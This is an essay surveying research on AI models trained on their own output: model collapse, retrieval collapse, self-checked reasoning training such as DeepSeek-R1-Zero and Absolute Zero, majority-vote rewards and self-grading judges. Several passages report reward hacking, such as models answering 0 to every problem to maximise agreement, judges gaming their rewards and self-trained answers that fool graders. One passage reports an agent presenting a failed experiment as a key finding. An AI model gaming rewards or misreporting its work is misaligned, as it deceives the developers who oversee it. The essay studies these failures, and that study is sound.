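Dohmatob and colleagues assume in *Strong Model Collapse* that the mistakes in synthetic text stay the same, which is partly realistic. If a model is ignorant of something, generating more text will repeat the same mistake. But models improve, and developers don't train on every page they find. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a project that used a language model's ratings to train a filter for educational value. The filter cut 1.3 trillion tokens of web text to 280 billion, and models trained on the smaller set did better on standard tests. That kind of selection can remove bad synthetic text, but it can also remove unusual human text that the rating model undervalues, and none of the formulas above takes this into account.

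### Results from 2026

More recent experiments have used larger models and examined the changes more closely. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which each have about 7 billion weights, on generated text for ten generations. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, which replaced the previous ones. The team started each generation from the original model, so any decline had to come from the data.

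Guo and colleagues also measured how closely similarity in meaning between two sentences matched similarity in grammatical structure. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a developer who checked only the first three generations would have seen an improvement. They explain the rise by analogy with human languages, which become more regular as one generation of learners passes them on to the next. Without pressure to communicate, the language then keeps getting simpler until it can express less.

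They also tried two filters. Discarding a random 30% of the passages did not sustain the score, but discarding the worst 30% did. To find the worst, a larger model judged each passage by tests such as whether a reader could answer questions from it. This is a form of outside check, as is keeping only solutions with correct answers. The result shows that the harm came from unselected text, not from machine authorship as such.

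A model can even improve at predicting natural data without training on any. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one part searches for computer programs whose output would be useful training material, and another part learns from that output. The system's error on several sets of natural data fell predictably as the team used more computing power. This is an early proof of concept, but it shows that self-training without human data does not always lead to decline. Unlike a model that only samples its own prose, this system learns from the output of programs it runs. That fits the argument Finzi and colleagues made with cellular automata, that running a computation can produce something worth learning.

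The most worrying recent result involves no training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when the search returns pages that the same model wrote. They gave a model a question and a set of real web pages, had it answer ten times, turned one or more of the answers into online articles, and put those among the pages for the next round. They used 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time.

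GPT-5.2 at first gave varied answers to a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch. After five rounds, all ten answers named the same people. One streamer who had been in half the original answers now appeared in all ten, and another who had appeared often was gone. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, different names survived, so the final list depended partly on chance.

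Simulations often collapsed after an article written by the model replaced a single page. On questions that asked the model to compare products, places or people, 22.8% of the simulations had collapsed after its article replaced one page, compared with 28.7% after its articles replaced every page. The models cited their own articles more often than the number of those articles would predict, even after the researchers controlled for the articles' quality.

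In the most realistic version of the simulation, about three quarters of the runs still collapsed, even though the original pages stayed in the pool and competed with the new ones. This complicates the case for accumulation, because keeping human data helps only if the system goes on using them. The simulations exaggerate the danger, because nobody added new human pages and every generated article answered exactly the question that the model would face again. But AI systems already retrieve machine-written pages from the web. Using an AI-text detector, Druck and Smith classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 as wholly or partly machine-written, up from 38.9% in January.

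### Human data and records of their origin

The rule with the strongest case is that developers should keep their human data and continue to train on them. In the Nature experiment, performance declined only slightly in the runs that kept 10% of the original text. In linear regression, error grows without limit if the original data are discarded, but rises only by a small, fixed amount if they are kept. Keeping human data is easier for established companies, which, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, already collected large amounts of text before machine writing became common. Shumailov and colleagues warn that this could give them a "first mover advantage" over newcomers. Archives also go out of date, so developers need a continuing supply of human text that covers new events, discoveries and expressions.

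Developers can't maintain that supply unless they can tell human text from generated text. This is easy within a developer's own training loop, since the developer can record which model wrote each passage, in which round, and any filter applied to it. The developer could use these records to limit the synthetic share, or to remove a bad batch and retrain. It is much harder for text from the web. Xie and Hu describe watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that let a program recognise generated text, but these help only when the company behind the generating model adds them. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share information about what their models have produced.

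Developers should also test for the loss of rare cases, because average scores can hide it. This loss may most affect people whose dialect, illness or circumstances rarely appear in the data. These people are also the least likely to be represented in a general test. Xie and Hu list warning signs to monitor from round to round, including fewer distinct phrases and worse performance on rare subjects. The tests should use a fixed set of human text that never enters training, and should continue past the first few rounds because Guo and colleagues saw early improvement.

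A general ban on training with self-generated data would be a poor remedy for collapse. It would stop developers from deliberately training models on their own output, where they know the text's origin and can filter it, but it would not stop chatbots from retrieving pages they wrote themselves. Developers also could not fully comply, because the web already contains much unlabelled machine-written text, some of it from their own earlier models. They would first need records of where text came from, and with good records they could prevent most of the harm without a ban.

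## Reasoning models that learn from their own checked answers

A developer can keep only a model's correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems, which is rarely possible with ordinary prose. *STaR* (2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", introduced the mathematics loop described earlier, in which a developer repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. When the model fails a problem, it tries again with the correct answer as a hint, and the developer adds its reasoning to the training data if it reaches that answer.

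The method works only if the model starts out better than chance. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, could not improve this way even at arithmetic. The filter also lets through a lot of bad reasoning on yes-or-no questions, because a guess is right half the time. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that the method often harms calibration, making the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

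### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the idea on a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights trained only to predict text. It then trained this model by reinforcement learning, without any human-written solutions, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For accuracy, a program checked the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against a reference answer, or ran the model's code on a set of tests. The format reward only required the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek left proofs out of the mathematics problems because their correctness is hard to determine. It also did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such scores.

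The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers with one another. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. If answer i received the reward rᵢ, its advantage was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆),

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that only accuracy counts and 4 of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

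The algorithm then changes the weights to increase the average over all answers of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function limits this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so making a good answer even more likely in one update doesn't raise the objective further. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself, and β, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, is the weight given to D. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the run.

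Training lasted 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored well below both figures. The model's answers also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this during training. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when reviewing its reasoning.

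However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which isn't surprising because the reward covered only the final answer and the format. DeepSeek added several stages to produce the finished model, DeepSeek-R1. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of these examples before reinforcement learning, and added a reward for keeping to one language.

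R1's AIME score rose from 59.0% early in this process to 79.8% at the end, about the same as R1-Zero's. On a test of following instructions, R1 scored 83.3% and R1-Zero 46.6%. The language reward slightly lowered performance, which gives a developer who looks only at scores some reason to leave it out. But people need readable reasoning to check how a model reached its answer.

### Models that write their own problems

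DeepSeek still relied on people to write the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write those too. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses one language model in two roles, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

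The outside check is Python, the programming language. The system runs each proposed program to find the right answer, and rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give a different output when run again. It also uses Python to check the solver's answers.

The solver earns a reward for each right answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

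r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty.

The system started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, a coding version of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion weights improved its average score from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests. Its combined average was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Several models trained on such problems still did better at mathematics alone. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since Qwen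 had already learned from a huge amount of existing text.

The method helped larger models more than smaller ones, and it improved Meta's Llama-3.1-8B by only 3.2 points. The Llama model also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning. They call this an "uh-oh moment" and ask for research on training that takes safety into account. Occasional lapses in one small model are weak evidence of a general tendency, but the reward would not discourage them, because Python checks only the program's output, not the reasoning the model writes beforehand.

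Later systems use other sources of feedback. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions for a solver that has to search for information, and both improve without human-written questions or answers.

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes a step further and does without an outside check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, describe how it works. A Questioner writes a problem, a Solver answers it several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Questioner's reward is

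r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when all of them do. The system then trains the Solver on questions where p is close to one half.

R-Zero worked well at first. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on seven mathematics tests, it raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion weights, from 42.6 to 48.9. The Absolute Zero method raised it only to 46.5, though it trained the model on programs instead of mathematics problems. R-Zero's weakness is that p measures agreement. If half of the Solver's answers contain the same mistake, R-Zero treats the question as ideal and rewards the Solver for repeating the mistake.

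### When the majority answer replaces the answer key

There is a good reason to trust a majority, up to a point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard result. If each of N attempts is independently right with probability p, the probability that more than half are right is

P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of N. When p is above one half, P approaches 1 as N grows. Suppose that a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 31 attempts is then right about 87% of the time. If the model gives the right one only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 13% of the time, and more attempts make it worse. So voting improves answers to questions on which the model is already more often right than wrong, and does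 the opposite on the rest.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using votes among its own answers. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer to that problem and 0 otherwise. For comparison, the team trained the same model with the true answers.

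When trained on either MATH (12,000 problems) or a set of 919 older AIME problems, the model that learned from votes did about as well on new competition problems as the one that learned from true answers, with roughly double the accuracy of the untrained model. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it also improved quickly at first. But its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training on true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. Performance also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes through the problems.

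The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had found a simpler way to make its answers agree. It wrote a string of nearly random tokens and then gave the same answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under the reward, which depends only on agreement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on the majority vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

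*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model after 846 steps of training on votes. On two science questions, one about preparing a sugar solution and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model worked out the right answer in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It earned the full reward both times because all its other attempts also ended in 0. In less extreme cases, the model just becomes more confident. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose much faster under training on votes than under training on true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

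Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies on DAPO:

- They tested the model during training on 1% of the problems, for which they had the true answers, and stopped at the peak. Performance peaked at almost the same point on every test, so this small sample was enough.
- They took all the votes from the original model before training began. A model can't earn this reward by answering 0 to everything, since the target answers no longer change along with the model. Training was stable and the results were about as good.
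- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by how often the original model's answers agreed. The model showed no sign of collapse after three passes, and did about as well as one trained on the true answers to the whole set.

Only the first of these requires any true answers, but the other two depend on the original model being right often enough. Newer methods intervene when right answers start to disappear from the votes, or compare answers to related questions. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these safeguards reduce the problem, but there is still no independent guarantee that a reward based on consensus is correct.

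### Rise and collapse in longer runs

A model can collapse even with an outside check on its answers. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming, using a grader that ran each program and gave a reward of 1 or 0. In one run, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

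That was a single run, but Lin saw the same pattern in shorter runs of ten 20-step stages, where each stage started from the model the previous one produced. Averaged over five repetitions, the 7-billion-weight model ended at 11.8% and a 3-billion-weight version at 4.9%. In a separate test, the common safeguard of penalizing a model for moving too far from a reference model did not prevent the collapse. Lin suggests that the penalty even slowed recovery, because the reference for each new stage was the damaged model from the end of the last one.

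Lin argues that early training strengthens useful behaviour the model already has, while further training narrows it to a few brittle patterns that happen to earn rewards. Keeping earlier copies of the model helps. When Lin restarted training from the copy saved at step 50, the model was at 81% after another 20 steps, but it ended at zero when restarted from the copy saved at step 150. Stopping each stage near its peak raised the larger model's final score to 22.2% over three repetitions. Switching to GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, raised it to 20.7% over five, but performance still fell by about 17 points from its peak within each stage.

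DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved over 10,400 steps, so collapse is not inevitable. Its base model was nearly a hundred times as large as Lin's, and each of Lin's stages used only 50 training problems, which may have let narrow solutions succeed sooner. Either difference could explain the contrast.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and tested it on 500 mathematics problems that it had not trained on. (They required an exact match with the reference answer, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

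| Round | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

By the end, the model was less accurate and had fewer ways of reaching a right answer. Performance also rose, levelled off and then declined with the other methods tested, including STaR and Absolute Zero, which use outside checks.

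They propose a way to stop in time without any true answers. After each round, they train a very small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder it finds the next round's text to predict:

Cₜ = L(Dₜ) − L(Dₜ₋₁),

where Dₜ is the data from round t and L is the small model's average error per token. If Cₜ is close to zero, the new round contains little that the last one didn't. In the R-Zero run, this happened in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Stopping once Cₜ had stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds raised the average final accuracy across the methods from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the best that anyone could have chosen with hindsight. The measure detects novelty, though, and not truth. A round full of new mistakes would also have a high Cₜ, so it can't replace a test with known answers.

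### The gap between producing and checking answers

Song and colleagues offer an explanation for why gains run out when a model checks itself. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers, and let f_g stand for the answers that remain after a checker g has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

When a model checks its own answers, the checker g is the model f itself. The gap is how much the model can improve by imitating the answers that pass the check, plus or minus the error in that imitation.

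Suppose a model answers a question 1,000 times and gets it right 300 times. A checker keeps 251 of the right answers and 235 of the wrong ones, as the language-model checker did in the earlier example. Filtering raises the share of right answers from 30% to 52%, a gap of 22 points. After training, the model gets about 52% right. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a second round of filtering removes nothing, because the model now produces only answers that the checker has already accepted, so the gap is zero and the model stays at 52%.

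Real models behave less neatly, but Song and colleagues found much the same pattern in them. They had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights judge their own answers to school mathematics problems and train on the ones they accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, as quickly in the large models as in the small ones. Part of the apparent improvement in the first round came only from the smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format.

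The gap depends on the task. For trivia questions it was below one percentage point in every Qwen-2 model tested, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything, even though a finished grid is much easier to check than to produce. Smaller models apparently couldn't reason well enough to check a grid. The Qwen-2 model with 72 billion weights got 8.8% of its answers right, and filtering added 17 points.

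Majority voting also has a gap, but it closes once all the answers agree, even if they agree on a mistake. An exact answer key removes every wrong answer, so on any question the model sometimes gets right, the gap stays open until the model always gets it right. This helps explain how DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept improving for so long. It also means that a developer with a good answer key will eventually run short of problems at the right level of difficulty, and a proposer can supply more.

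### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. One test compares how often a model succeeds on a single attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in many attempts. If training only improved reliability, the single-attempt rate would rise but the many-attempt rate would not.

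Some of the evidence fits that description. Song and colleagues found that after several rounds of self-checking, models did better when they had a few attempts at each problem but worse when they had many. They suggest that the models lost rare correct answers because they failed to recognise them. Both STaR and GRPO also need the model to succeed occasionally before they can reinforce anything. DeepSeek attributes much of R1-Zero's success to its base model, whose training data included a large amount of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero's reasoning may have come partly from other AI systems.

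Other results are harder to explain this way. In the R-Zero run, the success rate within eight attempts rose slightly along with the rate for a single attempt, and both fell only after the peak. The coding version of Qwen improved by 15 points at mathematics after practising only on programs. Even if it already knew the mathematics, as it may have, the training helped it use that knowledge in a field it had not practised.

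The distinction also becomes less clear as problems get longer. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability on each step to 98%, it will succeed about 36% of the time. Strictly speaking, the model could already solve the problem before training, but too rarely for anyone to notice or make use of it.

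The difference between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an existing one is probably best treated as one of degree. The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from fairly small models, often trained with no outside check, so it doesn't show a limit on what larger models can learn from exact checks and a steady supply of harder problems. DeepSeek expects such training to take AI beyond human ability at any task that a program can reliably evaluate. The distinction matters less for decisions about permission. If a model's success rate at a dangerous task rises from one in 70,000 to one in three, a small risk may become a serious one, whether or not the ability is new.

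### The cost of a ban

A ban on self-generated data would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1-Zero and every other system in this section. Developers would have to pay people to write solutions instead, which would be slow and expensive. DeepSeek argues that this would also produce worse models, because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn.

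The ban would also be easy to get around. DeepSeek used R1's output to train several smaller models from other families. The ban would not apply to those models, because they learned from another model's text. Developers might respond by training on the output of one another's models, with no better checks than before.

In return, the ban would prevent the collapses that Shafayat, Lin and Wang and their colleagues describe. These mostly harm the developer, who loses the money spent on a training run, because a model that answers 0 to every question is unlikely to reach the public. The remedies also take little effort. A developer can set aside a small set of problems with known answers, test the model on them throughout training, and keep earlier copies to go back to. In DAPO, 1% of the problems came to about 174. It would be reasonable to require this of any developer whose model supplies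 its own rewards.

When a model also writes its own problems, as in Absolute Zero, the developer should keep a record of them. People may want to know whether the model practised on anything they would not have chosen, and without a record they can't look this up as they could with a human-written set.

Training a model on its own checked answers works so well because the checks are exact, but some dangerous tasks can also be checked exactly. A program can test whether an attack on a computer system succeeded as easily as it can test whether a sum is right. A rule about where the training data come from would treat these two tasks alike, so permission should depend on what the model is learning to do.

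## Models that grade their own answers

A program can check a sum, but not whether an essay is well written, advice is honest or a reply to a distressed person is kind. For tasks like these, developers have long paid people to compare pairs of answers. They train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which answer people would choose, and use its scores for reinforcement learning. A language model can also make the comparisons, and if it is the same model that wrote the answers, training may run without any outside check.

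### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answers as harmful. They started with a model that had been trained on human ratings only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. They also wrote a "constitution", a set of principles in ordinary language, to guide the model's judgments.

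In the first stage, the model revised its own answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's answer recommends an app. Instructed to identify what was harmful in that answer, the model writes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It is then instructed to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking. The team had the model make four revisions per prompt, using one of 16 principles chosen at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the results. The training data also included answers to ordinary requests, to keep the model helpful. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers. With large models, skipping the criticism and requesting only a revision worked almost as well.

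In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model read both, along with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label for that pair. The team then trained a preference model on these labels. In the usual formula, a preference model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is

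P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. A label of 60% for A corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 between the scores, and a label of 99% to a difference of 4.6. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its labels were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot learned to give extreme answers. The team got better results by limiting those labels to between 40% and 60%. Reinforcement learning on the preference model's scores then produced the final chatbot.

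Crowdworkers judged this chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison somewhat favoured it, because crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the chatbot became harsh, or added stock phrases telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model had rewarded such phrases, so people had to read the answers to notice the problem.

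People still wrote the principles, the worked examples for the feedback model and 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They also supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, so AI feedback covered only one of the chatbot's two goals.

Some newer methods combine model judges with other evidence. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge model supplies part of the reward and a rule-based check supplies the rest, because a model can learn to raise the judge's scores by praising itself in its predictions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains the judge itself by rewarding it for criticisms that resemble those people wrote. That judge also learned to exploit its reward, first by writing far too many criticisms in an attempt to cover everything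 a person might have mentioned, and then, under a revised reward, by repeating the same criticism over and over.

### One model as writer and judge

Anthropic's preference model stayed fixed while the chatbot learned from it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that a fixed judge trained on human preferences may limit a model to about human level. They used a single model as writer and judge so that its writing and judging could improve together.

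The researchers first produced Model 1 by fine-tuning Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the current model wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and scored every answer from 0 to 5 for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise. It scored each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt then formed a training pair.

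The training method, direct preference optimisation, does without a separate preference model. It puts

r(y) = β log(p(y) / p₀(y))

into the formula above, where p(y) is the probability of answer y under the model in training, p₀(y) is its probability at the start of the round, and β is a constant, here 0.1. Training makes the winner of each pair more likely and the loser less likely, relative to where they started. The model therefore learns whatever separates the answers it scored highly from the ones it scored poorly, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

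| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

Only Models 2 and 3 had trained on self-generated answers. GPT-4 decided the wins, and language models tend to favour longer answers, so some of the improvement may be due to length alone. The researchers themselves also preferred the later models in a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts. On the prompts used for the win rate, the method brought no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues think it mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

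The model improved less at judging than at writing. Training on the human-based examples had raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added only three percentage points. A fixed model wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each round, so the process was not fully self-contained.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tested the method on a smaller Llama 3 model with a control on answer length. The win rate rose from 22.9% to 26.9%, 30.4% and 34.9% over the first three rounds, then only to 35.5% in the fourth. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout, so length can't explain all of the improvement.

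### Self-preference

A model that judges its own work may favor it regardless of quality, a bias known as self-preference that is difficult to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right every time, and that early studies did not separate correct judgments from bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every model tested ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. A judge may not need the name to favor its own answer, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was stronger for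 answers the judge correctly identified as its own.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own answers and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

### Mistakes that the judge also makes

Self-preference would do limited harm if it raised all of a model's scores equally, because training depends on the differences between them. Mistakes that look right to the model are more dangerous. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6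 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, which GPT-6 Astra reported as a key finding about the models. A judge that shared GPT-6 Astra's understanding of the experiment might well have given the report a high score.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when a model trains on such judgments. The experiment used school mathematics so that Zhou could check the judgments against an answer key. A Qwen3 model with about 4 billion weights wrote answers, judged them without seeing the key and trained on its own preferences. It had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After self-training, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were right, the same as before. The wrong answers it accepted were tidy and fairly short,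 with mistakes in the arithmetic. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded right answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's scores barely changed.

Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is then

gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

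After training, the model answered about 20% of questions correctly, but it approved about 91% of its wrong answers and rejected only about 4% of its right ones. Its own grades therefore put its accuracy at about 92%, a gap of 72 percentage points. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right can't overrate itself by much. When the same model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. Self-grading is therefore riskiest on hard tasks. Essays and advice have no answer key for measuring accuracy, so a developer may not know how large the gap could be.

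The new mistakes also fooled other judges. The table gives the results from the run where this effect was smallest.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Larger model, same family (Qwen3-14B) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, only if all accept | 44% | 55% |

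The rise was largest for the model that had written the answers, which suggests that reward hacking is worse when the same model writes and judges them. But the models evidently treat many of the same features as signs of a plausible answer.

Training a model on its own grades may fail only after a long run. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards based on its own answers to questions about its solutions. Its accuracy improved at first, but fell sharply in a much longer run while the reward kept rising.

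### Whether to allow it

Difficulty is a better reason than speed for letting models grade their own answers. An expert may need hours to assess a research plan or a long report, and as models improve there will be more answers that few people can assess at all. Supporters of self-judging argue that people can't grade answers fast enough, but at a minute each, the 182,831 comparisons for harm in *Constitutional AI* would have taken one person about a year and a half of full-time work, which a large company could easily afford.

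A ban would also stop some safety training. Bai and colleagues used self-generated criticism to make a chatbot less harmful. They put its goals in a short list that anyone could read, so nobody had to infer them from thousands of private ratings. They add that the method could spare people the unpleasant work of provoking a model into saying terrible things. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, that study measured the faults with public benchmarks, so it supports letting AI design safety training more than letting a model grade itself.

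The main argument against allowing this training is that it can reinforce mistakes nobody sees. A model trained on the majority vote among its own answers may end up answering 0 to everything, but no company would release such a model. A model trained on its own opinion of its honesty or helpfulness may become more persuasive while staying just as wrong, and people could mistake the change for an improvement. Its answers may also carry traits that no reader would notice. Bai and colleagues themselves warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release models that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

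### Possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is to use a different model as judge, which removes the simplest form of self-preference. The judge should also come from another family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, models favoured answers from their own family about as much as their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of the same bias in models that judge text about images. Zhou's results show that even judges from other families accept many of the same mistakes, and training the model that writes the answers against all three judges together did not help.

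Changing what the judge did worked much better. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so this share can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The writer got about 80% wrong. The judge did better largely because it could reason first, an advantage that would shrink on problems too hard for both. The method also requires a program that can compare the two answers, which may be difficult for essays because two good ones on the same subject may have little in common.

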